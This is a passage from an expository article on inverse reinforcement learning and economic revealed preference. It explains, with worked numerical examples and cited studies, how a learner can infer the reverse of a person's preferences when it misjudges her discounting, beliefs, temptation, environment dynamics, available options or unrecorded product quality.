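At the learner's discount factor, both reward functions make the café worth 1 point more than going straight home. They predict the same behavior, so the learner can't determine from her behavior which is right. At the woman's real discount factor, the rival reward function makes the café worth 1 point less than going straight home, so the preferred action changes. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the numbers are larger, such as x = 2,000 when the learner's factor is 0.900 and hers is 0.901.

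A system that used the rival reward with the wrong discount factor would still send her to the café, because the two errors cancel. Harm can follow if someone later corrects the discount factor but keeps the reward, or adds an option that changes the timing. For example, if the woman could stay at the café, the system would keep her there because staying delays the 200-point penalty for leaving.

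### Why the guarantee stops at 0.5

This example is a complete reversal, with a STARC distance of 1, because there is only one choice and the rival reverses the preference. Theorem 4 gives a weaker result for every human model whose predictions stay the same when someone adds a bonus and a repayment that cancel, which includes all three standard models. If the discount factor in such a model is wrong at all, then in any environment where actions affect what happens next, the distance between the true and inferred rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

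The figure of 0.5 comes from a case in which two people with opposite rewards behave identically. Suppose one woman gets 182 points for entering the café and loses 200 on leaving, while another loses 182 on entering and gains 200 on leaving. Both have a discount factor of 0.91, so the café is worth 0 to each of them, the same as going straight home. But if Skalse and Abate's measure uses the learner's factor of 0.90, the café is worth 2 points to the first woman and −2 to the second, and the distance between their rewards is 1. Because the two women behave identically, the learner has to infer the same reward for both, and that reward must be at least 0.5 away from one woman's true reward.

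A Boltzmann-rational learner would infer that both women are indifferent, and indifference is exactly 0.5 from each woman's preference. So the theorem proves that the learner can miss a preference entirely, but doesn't by itself prove that it will infer the opposite one. Two definite preferences 0.5 apart would agree more than they disagree, although Skalse and Abate call such rewards nearly unrelated.

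Both women are indifferent about the café at their own discount factor, so the learner is right about which route they prefer. It is wrong only if someone judges their rewards at a discount factor they don't use. The café example with x = 200 is more troubling because the rival reward is wrong at the woman's real discount factor.

### A small error about how the world works

Theorem 5 gives the same bound of 0.5 when the learner is wrong about the *dynamics*, the probabilities of each action's results. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the floor may be slippery. On a dry floor, a person who steps right moves right. On a slippery floor, she moves right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way.

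The following rewards, for example, have the effect they describe:

| Reward function | Straight right | Diagonally right | Average for stepping right on a slippery floor | Reward for stepping right on a dry floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | −1 | 2 | (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 | −1 |

Moves to the left earn the same amounts with the opposite sign, and moves straight up or down earn zero. People with these two reward functions behave identically on a slippery floor, where both step right, but on a dry floor the first steps right and the second steps left. If a learner infers the wrong reward function from watching someone on a slippery floor and gives it to a robot on a dry floor, the robot will go the wrong way.

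Most floors are less slippery than this, but larger rewards can compensate. If she slips only 2% of the time, the second reward function needs to give 99 points for each diagonal move instead of 2.

### How often would this happen?

All three theorems describe the worst case. A single pair of reward functions, however strange, is enough for a human model to fail Skalse and Abate's test. In the slippery-floor example, the second reward function describes someone who hates moving right but loves slipping while doing it. A learner told that the reward for moving right doesn't depend on slipping would rule out that reward function.

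A limit on the size of rewards would do the same for the café example. If every reward must be between -10 and 10 points, x can be at most 10, and an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the café's value by at most 0.1 points. A preference of 1 point would keep its direction, and only preferences weaker than 0.1 points could reverse.

Assuming that people are right more often than wrong excludes the opposite planner, but it doesn't prevent the errors in Theorems 4 and 5. The people in these examples can all choose perfectly according to their own rewards. The learner is wrong about their patience or their surroundings.

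Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the allowed rewards to exclude the troublesome pairs might avoid Theorems 4 and 5, but they warn that the true reward must remain allowed. A limit of 10 points would wrongly exclude a patient who dreads an operation by 90 points and values her recovery at 100. They also describe a probabilistic version of their test. If a set of reward functions contains the true one 95% of the time, the learner always chooses from that set, and the human model passes the test within it, then the inferred reward will be close to the true one at least 95% of the time. Finding such a set for real people is difficult.

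Skalse and Abate reported in their 2023 paper that knowledge about the true reward makes little difference to this kind of result, but that paper's all-or-nothing standard couldn't distinguish a trivial error from a reversal. In the longer 2024 paper, they leave a fuller study of restricted and probabilistic versions to future work and call for more experiments. They cite a 2021 experiment by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong human model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors can shrink as the model improves. Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously, checking what it infers, and combining it with other sources of data.

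## How do false beliefs, temptation and long plans reverse what actions seem to show?

An action is evidence of what a person wants only if we know what she expected it to achieve. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who travels to a café that has closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed can't conclude that she went for coffee, so it may infer that she wanted a walk.

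### False beliefs

Suppose coffee is worth 5 points to her, the walk is worth −2, and she is 90% sure that the café is open. She expects 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 points from the trip, so she goes. A learner that models her as only 20% sure can still explain the trip by inferring that coffee is worth more than 10 points to her. This overestimates how much she likes coffee, but correctly gives it a positive value. If the learner models her as certain that the café is closed, no value for coffee can explain the trip. The learner must then explain it by giving the walk itself a positive value, when its true value to her is negative.

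A false belief can also reverse the inferred order of two options. Suppose the woman at the canteen prefers curry to salad by 3 points, but wrongly suspects that the curry contains peanuts, which would make it 10 points worse for her. She takes the salad whenever she puts the chance of peanuts above 30%, and a learner that assumes she knows the recipe infers that she prefers salad. The inferred order is wrong whenever the probability she gives to the harm, times its size, exceeds her preference for curry. This happens easily when the preference is mild, but can also happen with a strong preference if the allergy is serious.

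Experience corrects some of these errors. Someone who finds the café closed will probably not come back at the same hour the next day. Other false beliefs can last for years. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. If she recovers anyway, she may keep believing in it, and a learner that assumes she knows it doesn't work may infer that she takes it for its side effects. (A rater who wrongly believes an answer is accurate can mislead a reward model in a similar way.) They also describe someone who keeps forgetting her passwords, from which a learner might infer that she likes resetting them.

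The learner needs to model which way a person's belief is wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the learner allows only for random mistakes, it can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

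### Temptation

Most IRL methods assume *exponential discounting*, with the same discount factor for every step of delay. Someone who discounts this way never changes her mind merely because time has passed, but real people do. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. *Hyperbolic discounting* reproduces this pattern by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, the $110 is worth slightly more from a month away (3.44 against 3.23), but $100 today is worth much more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55).

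*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A *naive* one assumes she will weigh her options later as she does now, while a *sophisticated* one foresees that she will change her mind. In the paper's example, Alice and Beth set out for a vegetarian café. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route and goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

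The following numbers produce Alice's behavior. A donut gives her 6 points when she arrives and takes away 3 one step later. The café gives her 8 points one step after she arrives. If delay doesn't matter, the café is worth 8 points and the donut 3. She starts three steps from the donut shop and five from the café, and k is 1.

| Where Alice is | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
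| At the start | 6/4 − 3/5 = 0.90 | 8/7 = 1.14 |
| At the donut shop's door | 6 − 3/2 = 4.50 | 8/4 = 2.00 |

A learner that looks only at where she ate infers that she prefers donuts. In the simplest case, she can have a small reward now or a larger one d steps later, and she takes the small one if the larger is less than 1 + kd times as big, where k is how steeply she discounts delayed rewards. With k = 1 and a wait of two steps, temptation can reverse her preference for any reward less than three times as big as the immediate one.

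On Evans and colleagues' map, however, another branch of the same donut shop is closer to Alice's starting point. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone there.

### Two donuts and one detour

Evans and colleagues built a learner that could use such clues. It calculated how likely the observed actions were under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, naivety and random error. In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop in two of three episodes and took Beth's detour to the café in the other. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A learner that did not model hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as a random mistake.

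A probability of 0.59 is only a little better than a coin toss, so the richer model avoided a confident reversal but did not establish what the agent wanted. The probability rose when the researchers assumed from the start that large random errors were less likely, because the detour was then harder to explain as a mistake.

The researchers also showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. That is not statistically different from an even split, but if people had simply counted meals, nearly all of them would have said the agent preferred donuts.

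In another experiment, 120 people learned that the agent knew the restaurants and had gone to the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Without that background, two smaller groups (31 and 40 people) more often suggested a false belief or a different preference, for example that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop or that Beth was on her way to a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. Temptation explains Alice's route only if she prefers the café to the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut. The learner's three most likely explanations matched people's top three in both cases. The agent was fictional, so nobody could check whether these explanations were right, and Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard than human judgment.

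### Putting off work

Procrastination follows from the same discounting. Suppose Alice loses 1 point on the day she does a task and gains 1.8 points the day after. With k = 1, working today is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 to her, so she waits. Today, she values working tomorrow at −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1, so she means to start soon. The next morning the sums are the same, and she waits again. A learner that models her as rational predicts that she would start at once if the result were worth more than the effort. It therefore infers from her waiting that the task isn't worth doing, even though she would gain 0.8 points overall.

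A larger payment changes what she does:

| Payment the day after | Working today | Working tomorrow, seen from today | What Alice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 | Keeps meaning to work, never does |
| 2.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | Waits until the last possible day, then works |
| 3.6 | +0.8 | +0.7 | Works today |

The learner gets the sign wrong permanently if the payment is between 1 and 2 points, and until the deadline if it is between 2 and 3.

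Steinhardt and Evans simulated the inference for someone who behaves as in the middle row. Alice had nine days to finish a tedious task and did it on the ninth. The simulation fixed the effort of working at 1 and compared two learners. One assumed that she was rational apart from random errors, and the other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the first learner assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished it, that learner attributed the whole episode to random error, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The second learner never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

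After six days of data, the simpler learner assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer than it had at the start, and the ninth day's data only returned it to its initial uncertainty. An assistant that acted on this estimate on day six might already have removed the task from her list.

However, a learner that allows for procrastination can infer it where there is none. A patient person whose days vary may put off her tax return until she has a free afternoon. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, studied a simpler form of discounting, in which people multiply all future rewards by one extra factor. A factor of 1 means no special weight on the present. They proved that completion times alone can't rule out that a person is patient in this sense unless the analyst assumes something about how costs and benefits vary from day to day. In one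 example the true factor was 1, but analysts who assumed the wrong distribution of costs would have estimated it at between 0.561 and 0.819. Some of these wrong models fitted so well that an analyst with ordinary data would struggle to notice the error.

Naivety is also hard to measure. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, model a person who blames her lapses on other causes. She may learn to predict her behavior well without ever recognizing her bias toward the present, so existing tests can misclassify her as sophisticated.

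### Which preference is the true one?

Alice's donut is a reversal only if we count the café's later benefits at full value, and she would disagree with that at the donut shop's door. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1 point, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth +30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1 before buying, but after buying, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person buys the membership and then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person doesn't buy it, and a *resolute* person, who sticks to her original plan, buys it and exercises. Skalse and Abate point out that the discounting rule doesn't determine which of these is best.

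Observing more of a person's behavior won't necessarily reveal their preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his actions in a wide range of situations, so a standard IRL method gives no grounds for rejecting it, though we may reject it because of what we know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans discuss giving more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. This weighting is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary, and it matters just as much for users who spend longer on an app than they would like.

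### Ninety-nine days of dull work

A learner can also infer the reverse of a person's preference even when she acts exactly as she should, if the learner overlooks a much later reward that justifies unpleasant work. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. Suppose each day of work is worth −1 point to her and the goal is worth 150. The plan gains her 51 points, but a learner that leaves out the goal can explain her persistence only by inferring that she likes boring work.

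Checking predictions may not expose the error. A model in which she enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99 days out of 100. A model that has her goal right but wrongly predicts that she will take two days off is correct on only 98. Choosing the model with the better score would then select the reversed preference. That model would fail as soon as a shortcut appeared, because it would predict that she keeps doing the boring work.

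One might object that a person working towards a goal does the work differently from someone who enjoys it, and that detailed data would show the difference. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable, but point out that a model closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict better. In language modeling, simple statistics about which words follow which had long predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

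The records may also omit the goal. Websites often have a snapshot of many people but no long history of any one of them. Even a company that follows a user for years may record that she read course notes every night, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship.

### Does modeling the bias help?

If the learner knows the bias, irrational behavior can be more informative than rational behavior. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whichever reward function they had, so watching them removed only 0.3% of the learner's uncertainty. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching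 them removed half of the learner's uncertainty.

This advantage depends on the learner knowing about the bias. When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences could be worse than none, leaving the true reward function with less probability than it had before the learner saw any behavior. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a distant one, and a learner that assumed she was Boltzmann-rational inferred that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

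Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, a learner that modeled the right type of bias but got its strength wrong still did better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption. But all of this evidence comes from simulated people with one bias each, and real people have several at once.

### Learning the bias

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns rewards into actions, then searched for the rewards that would make the network act as the person did. They assumed that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. To rule out the opposite planner, they trained one version on tasks with known rewards and started another from a network that planned optimally.

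They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated people in small grids. For each method, they worked out the best plan under the inferred reward and measured how much of the possible true reward it earned:

| How the learner treated the person's planning | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
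| Learned it, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it without either aid | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. When the simulated person was optimal, the unaided learner predicted 72% of her actions in new grids, compared with 64% when it started from an optimal planner. The unaided learner still learned almost nothing useful about what she wanted.

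The neural network also introduced errors of its own. When the person acted optimally, an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the two main learned versions recovered about 87% and 86%. Although the exact method assumed optimal behavior, it also recovered about 96% from naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters who made no random errors. Temptation evidently did little harm in these grids, perhaps because people usually reached the best reward anyway. The averages are therefore better evidence about random error than about reversals.

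In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer reward directly from behavior, without a model of planning. The network scored nearly the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. In simulated robot tasks, it also learned from demonstrations in which the arm reached for the mirror image of its goal. It could undo this complete reversal because its training data paired many mirrored movements with the true goals.

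Such a network relies on people behaving as they did in training. If it learned from mirrored movements, it would send the robot the wrong way when someone reached straight for what she wanted. It also needs examples with known rewards, which are easy to get in a simulator. But as Chan and colleagues point out, to collect such examples from real people, researchers would first have to infer what those people wanted, and could make the same mistakes they hoped to correct.

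Recent work can infer some beliefs from behavior. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who forgot what they had seen in a maze and then acted sensibly on their faulty memories. Their method used fewer than 100 steps to estimate how fast a person forgot and track what she currently believed, but it was given the maze and her goal. *MA-UITD* (2026) estimates the beliefs of several interacting agents from their behavior and then infers their rewards. It leaves inferring both together to future work. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of economics and machine learning, still describe both fields as assuming that people maximize expected reward given their beliefs.

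Even the right model of temptation can leave the preference undetermined. Skalse and Abate proved that, in almost any environment, unlimited data from a hyperbolic discounter may not reveal what would be best for her under exponential discounting. As in the café example in the last section, a bonus and a later repayment can cancel out under her own discounting but not under another kind.

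## What if the learner is wrong about which options the person had?

A learner can be right about a person's beliefs, patience and plans and still infer the reverse of her preference if it is wrong about which options she had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shop that stocks a cheap packet of peanuts in dull packaging and an expensive one in flashy packaging with fewer peanuts inside. A shopper notices only the flashy packet, so she buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

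The robot assumed she was choosing between two packets, but her *choice set*, the options she was actually choosing among, contained only one. If she overlooks an option, or if it has sold out like the canteen's curry, the learner counts it as rejected even though she never turned it down.

RLHF is less exposed to this error because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the question put to the rater fixes the choice set. A rater who compares two answers has both in front of her, although she may not read both to the end. A learner that observes people acting has to guess what else they could have done, because nobody records it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, treats each step of a demonstration as a choice among all possible actions, including any that a real demonstrator might not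 know about.

### How the assumed options change the answer

Freedman and colleagues assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational. After seeing her choose c, the learner updates the probability of each possible list of reward weights θ:

$$P(\theta \mid c, C) \propto \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}\; P(\theta)$$

The fraction is the usual Boltzmann probability of choosing c, where C is now the set of options the learner assumes she had. If C contains only the flashy packet, the fraction is 1 whatever she wants, so the learner learns nothing from the purchase. If C also contains the dull packet, the same purchase becomes evidence that she dislikes cheap peanuts.

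The error can be worse when the assumed set also leaves out an option the person rejected. Suppose a woman loses 1 point for every minute she walks. She can walk to work by a 5-minute route or a 6-minute route, and she takes the shorter one. The learner has an old map that omits the 6-minute route and shows two shortcuts, of 1 and 2 minutes, that have since closed. It therefore infers that she chose the longest of three available routes.

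The table compares two explanations that the learner considers equally likely beforehand, with β = 1. In one she loses a point per minute, and in the other she gains one.

| Routes the learner assumes (minutes) | Chance of the 5-minute route if she dislikes walking | Chance if she likes walking | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 (the real set) | 73% | 27% | Dislikes it, 2.7 to 1 |
| 1, 2, 5 (the old map) | 1.3% | 94% | Likes it, 71 to 1 |
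| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1.3% | 26% | Likes it, 20 to 1 |

The reversal is strongest when the chosen option is the worst in the assumed set, as on the old map. Every alternative then looks better than the one she chose, so the learner can explain her choice only by inferring that she wants what she was trying to minimize. If the learner could pick any weight for walking, a higher weight would always fit better. With the 6-minute route added, the best-fitting weight is about +0.43 points per minute, which still has the wrong sign. With one feature and one observed choice, the best-fitting weight has the wrong sign whenever the chosen option is worse than the average of the assumed options.

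### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues sort a learner's errors about the person's options by how the set the learner assumes overlaps with the set the person had, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option in the two sets combined.

| Class | The learner's assumed set | Could she choose the best option? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some real options | Yes |
| A2 | Includes all real options and adds false ones | Yes |
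| A3 | Omits some real options and adds false ones | Yes |
| B2 | Includes all real options and adds false ones | No |
| B3 | Omits some real options and adds false ones | No |

There is no B1, because a learner that only omits options can't add a best option that she lacked.

The old map is an example of B3, the class to which Freedman and colleagues trace the worst reversals. They reason that a B2 learner's assumed set includes everything the person could have chosen, so if she had at least two options, it includes something worse than her choice. But the peanut shopper's case is B2, and she had only one option, so the packet she bought can be the worst in the assumed set, as it is here. The last row of the walking table is also B2, and there the sign is wrong even though the person had two options.

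In the paper's example, a simulated person dislikes both lava and long routes, but she can choose only between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the learner assumes she had a B2 set of options, it correctly infers that she dislikes lava but wrongly infers that she likes long routes. If it assumes a B3 set in which her route is the longest and crosses the most lava, it wrongly infers that she likes both.

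### The gridworld experiment

To measure the harm from such errors, Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava, a goal in one corner and a cost or benefit for each step. They first listed every route that would be optimal under at least one possible reward function. For each class of error, they drew six random pairs of real and assumed sets per grid, for 24 runs. The simulated person picked the best route in her real set. The robot then inferred her reward function from the real set and again from the assumed one, and planned a route each time. *Regret* was the true reward lost by planning from the assumed set instead of the real one.

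The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot earned. But mean regret was 2.059 in B3, compared with 0.228 in B2 and −0.001 in A3. The worst B3 run had a regret of 24.7, while the worst runs in the other two classes reached 1.6 and 1.2.

That single B3 run accounts for half of the class's total regret. With 24 runs, the mean of 2.059 has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is a poor estimate of the average harm. The runs are better evidence that B3 errors are usually harmless and occasionally disastrous. We would expect this if the damage depends on the chosen route being at or near the bottom of the assumed set.

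### Why two of the errors cancel

Mean regret was 0.04 in A1 and −0.04 in A2. The two figures are equal and opposite because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one error into the other. Suppose a person would choose the same route from a small set of routes as from a large one. The robot's plan earns 3 points if it assumes the small set and 4 if it assumes the large one. The robot therefore loses 1 point when it wrongly assumes the small set and gains 1 when it wrongly assumes the large set. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two mistakes are equally likely.

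If the learner assumes the person had extra options, the mistake can help when the person would have rejected them anyway. The learner treats those options as rejected, which gives it additional correct evidence about her preferences. The evidence is wrong if she would have preferred one of them, as in the peanuts example.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers should err toward a larger assumed set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This advice is wrong for the peanut shopper, because the robot erred by including a packet she hadn't seen. The random sets are also a weak basis for advice about people, as the researchers acknowledge. The reasons people overlook options may be related to how good the options are.

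In a fifth grid with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. So she never considered a route that avoided the lava altogether, and took a long route through it. The robot assumed she had rejected the safer route and inferred a badly wrong reward function, with a regret of 0.666.

### When the assumed set is too large

An experiment shows what can happen when a learner assumes that every option was available. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each from random subsets of ten goods sold at the university bookstore. They varied the prices, showed expensive goods more often, and showed five of the ten goods less often than the rest. They then fitted the same kind of choice model twice, once with the subsets the students had seen and once as if all ten goods had always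 been available.

| | Real choice sets | All ten goods assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each extra dollar | −0.173 | −0.054 |
| Product 1, compared with product 10 | +0.368 | −1.411 |
| Product 5, compared with product 10 | +0.306 | −1.447 |

Assuming the wrong set of options made the students' dislike of high prices look less than a third as strong as it was. It also reversed their preferences between some pairs of products. At equal prices, the students liked product 1 best of all ten, but the wrong model ranked it sixth. The model treated a product that was often missing from the screen as one that students had repeatedly rejected.

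Abaluck and Adams-Prassl partly corrected this without using the real sets. If people see everything, standard models imply that raising a mug's price changes demand for a hat exactly as much as raising the hat's price changes demand for the mug. If prices also affect which goods people see, the two effects can differ, and the difference lets them infer how often people saw each good. This method gave products 1 and 5 positive values again, though with wide margins of error.

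However, *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) shows that the two effects can also differ when people see everything, if their income influences which good they prefer. Equal effects don't prove that people saw everything either. The paper also proves that some questions can be answered without knowing the choice sets. An economist who knows how demand responds to prices and incomes can work out how much a tax would cost consumers, provided the tax doesn't change which options they consider.

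### What a removed option reveals

Economists traditionally infer that a person prefers x to y if she chooses x when y is available. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, drop the assumption that she noticed y. They assume instead that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices. This holds for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, if removing a result from page two leaves page one unchanged.

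Under this assumption, if she chooses x when y is available but chooses something else when y is removed, she must have noticed y. She still chose x over y, so she prefers x to y.

Suppose the woman at the canteen makes the choices in the first two columns below. Two explanations fit them:

| On offer | She takes | What she notices if salad is her favorite | What she notices if salad is her least favorite |
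|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, pasta, salad | Curry | Curry, pasta | Everything |
| Curry, pasta | Curry | Both | Both |
| Pasta, salad | Pasta | Pasta | Both |
| Curry, salad | Salad | Both | Salad |

Removing pasta from the full menu changes her choice from curry to salad, so she must have noticed the pasta and preferred the curry. Her choices don't reveal how she ranks salad. She may like it best but overlook it whenever pasta is on the menu, or like it least and choose it only when she overlooks the curry.

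This method can also correct a reversal. Masatlioglu and colleagues give the example of a supermarket, with cereals standing in here for their unnamed products. A customer likes granola best, then muesli, then oats, then cornflakes, but she visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and the shop puts cornflakes in the first aisle whenever it has them. She therefore never buys muesli while cornflakes are in stock, and when the shop has only those two, she buys cornflakes. Under a cautious criterion proposed by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, cornflakes would count as better for her than muesli.

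Now suppose all four are in stock. The first aisle holds cornflakes and oats, and she takes oats. When the cornflakes sell out, muesli moves into the first aisle and she switches to it, so she must prefer oats to cornflakes. When the oats sell out too, granola moves in and she switches to that, so she must prefer muesli to oats. She therefore prefers muesli to cornflakes.

This cautious method cannot infer any preferences from perfectly consistent choices, because the person may notice only what she takes. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied the method to experimental data and could not recover a single preference for 63% of subjects. When they assumed that everyone notices at least two options, they recovered an average of 9 out of 45 comparisons per person, about a third of what they would recover by assuming full attention. Almost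 everyone whose choices fitted the original model also fitted the model with this extra assumption. But the assumption would be wrong for the peanut shopper, who noticed only one of the two packets, and the learner would again infer the reverse of her preference.

The original assumption can also fail. On a crowded shelf, removing a product she hasn't noticed may make another one easier to see. If she then switches to that one, the method wrongly implies that she had noticed the removed product and liked it less than her original choice.

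People's attention also varies from day to day. In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017) therefore assume only that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining ones. If removing pasta makes her choose curry less often, she must prefer curry to pasta. If she preferred pasta, she would choose curry only when she hadn't noticed the pasta, and removing it couldn't make her do that less often.

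### Which errors show themselves?

If the person makes a choice outside the assumed set, the set must be wrong, because the learner's model gives that choice a probability of zero. Freedman and colleagues leave such cases out of their five classes and recommend that the robot fall back on some safe behavior.

The learner would probably see evidence that the old map is wrong. If the woman walking to work is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes the 6-minute route, which the map omits, on 27% of days and has a 96% chance of taking it at least once in ten days. Adding that route to the map would remove this evidence without correcting the sign of the inferred preference. The learner would then have to notice that she takes the 5-minute route more often than the 6-minute one, which someone who enjoyed walking would not do.

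If the learner's assumed set includes every option the person really had, the person can never make a choice that the learner considers impossible. The peanut shopper could buy the flashy packet every week for years without exposing the robot's mistake.

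## How have economists inferred the wrong sign from choices?

In the practice called *revealed preference*, economists infer what people want from what they choose, using purchase records like the peanut shopper's. They use these inferences to predict what people will buy next and to judge which prices, taxes and products would make people better off. Kőszegi and Rabin point out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that economists have traditionally assumed people are fully rational when judging what would make them better off.

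Inferring a buyer's preferences from her choices also requires the economist to know what she knew about the options. If the records omit something that influenced her, even a perfectly rational buyer can appear to want the opposite of what she wants.

### When the records leave out quality

Suppose a woman who eats at a canteen likes good food and dislikes paying for it. Each extra euro takes 1 point off her rating of a dish, and each extra unit of quality adds 3 points. The canteen records prices and ratings but not quality.

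| Dish | Price | Quality (not recorded) | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup | €4 | 1 | −4 + 3 = −1 |
| Curry | €6 | 2 | −6 + 6 = 0 |
| Grilled fish | €8 | 3 | −8 + 9 = +1 |

A diner would always rather pay less for the same dish. But her ratings rise by half a point for each extra euro, so an economist who fits a straight line to prices and ratings will conclude that she likes high prices.

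Economists call this error *omitted-variable bias*. Let a be her true weight on price and b her weight on quality, and suppose that quality rises by d units, on average, for each extra euro. An extra euro then brings d units of quality, which add b × d points to her rating, and the fitted line credits all of those points to the price:

$$\text{estimated price weight} = a + b\,d = -1 + 3 \times 0.5 = +0.5$$

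The sign reverses once d exceeds one third. If d were 0.2, the estimate would be −0.4, which only blurs her dislike of high prices. If the more expensive dishes were worse, the estimate would exaggerate it. (The formula is exact for a straight line. In a logit model, the missing quality can also shrink the weight, as in Cramer's simulations.)

The line fits all three dishes perfectly, so it would predict her ratings well as long as price and quality rose together. It fails when someone acts on it, for example by charging €8 for the lentil soup. The line predicts that she would then rate the soup at +1, but her real rating would be −5.

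### What a wrong price weight does to the value of a product

Economists often also use the weight on price to convert everything else into money. Trajtenberg (1989), in *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations*, measured innovations in computed tomography (CT) scanners by the welfare they generated. He fitted a nested logit model of the choice among scanners to estimate the weights on their changing qualities.

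Economists normally convert a gain in a logit model into money by dividing it by the negative of the price weight. Suppose a better scanner is worth 1.5 points to a hospital, and each extra $100,000 in price takes off 1 point. The improvement is then worth $150,000. If missing information about quality turned the price weight into +0.5 per $100,000, the same calculation would value the improvement at −$300,000, implying that a better scanner harms the hospital.

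Economists usually fix this with an *instrument*, something that changes the price but is unrelated to the missing feature. In the canteen, this might be a tax that is higher on some dishes than others for reasons unrelated to their quality. The economist uses only the part of the price that comes from the tax. Each euro of tax lowers the woman's rating by 1 point, so the estimate returns to −1.

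This repair assumes that the tax is unrelated to the dishes' quality. If the more heavily taxed dishes were also better, by 0.4 units for each euro the tax added, the estimate would be −1 + 3 × 0.4 = +0.2, and she would again appear to like high prices. The economist can't check this assumption directly because the records don't include quality.

### Workers who seem to like danger

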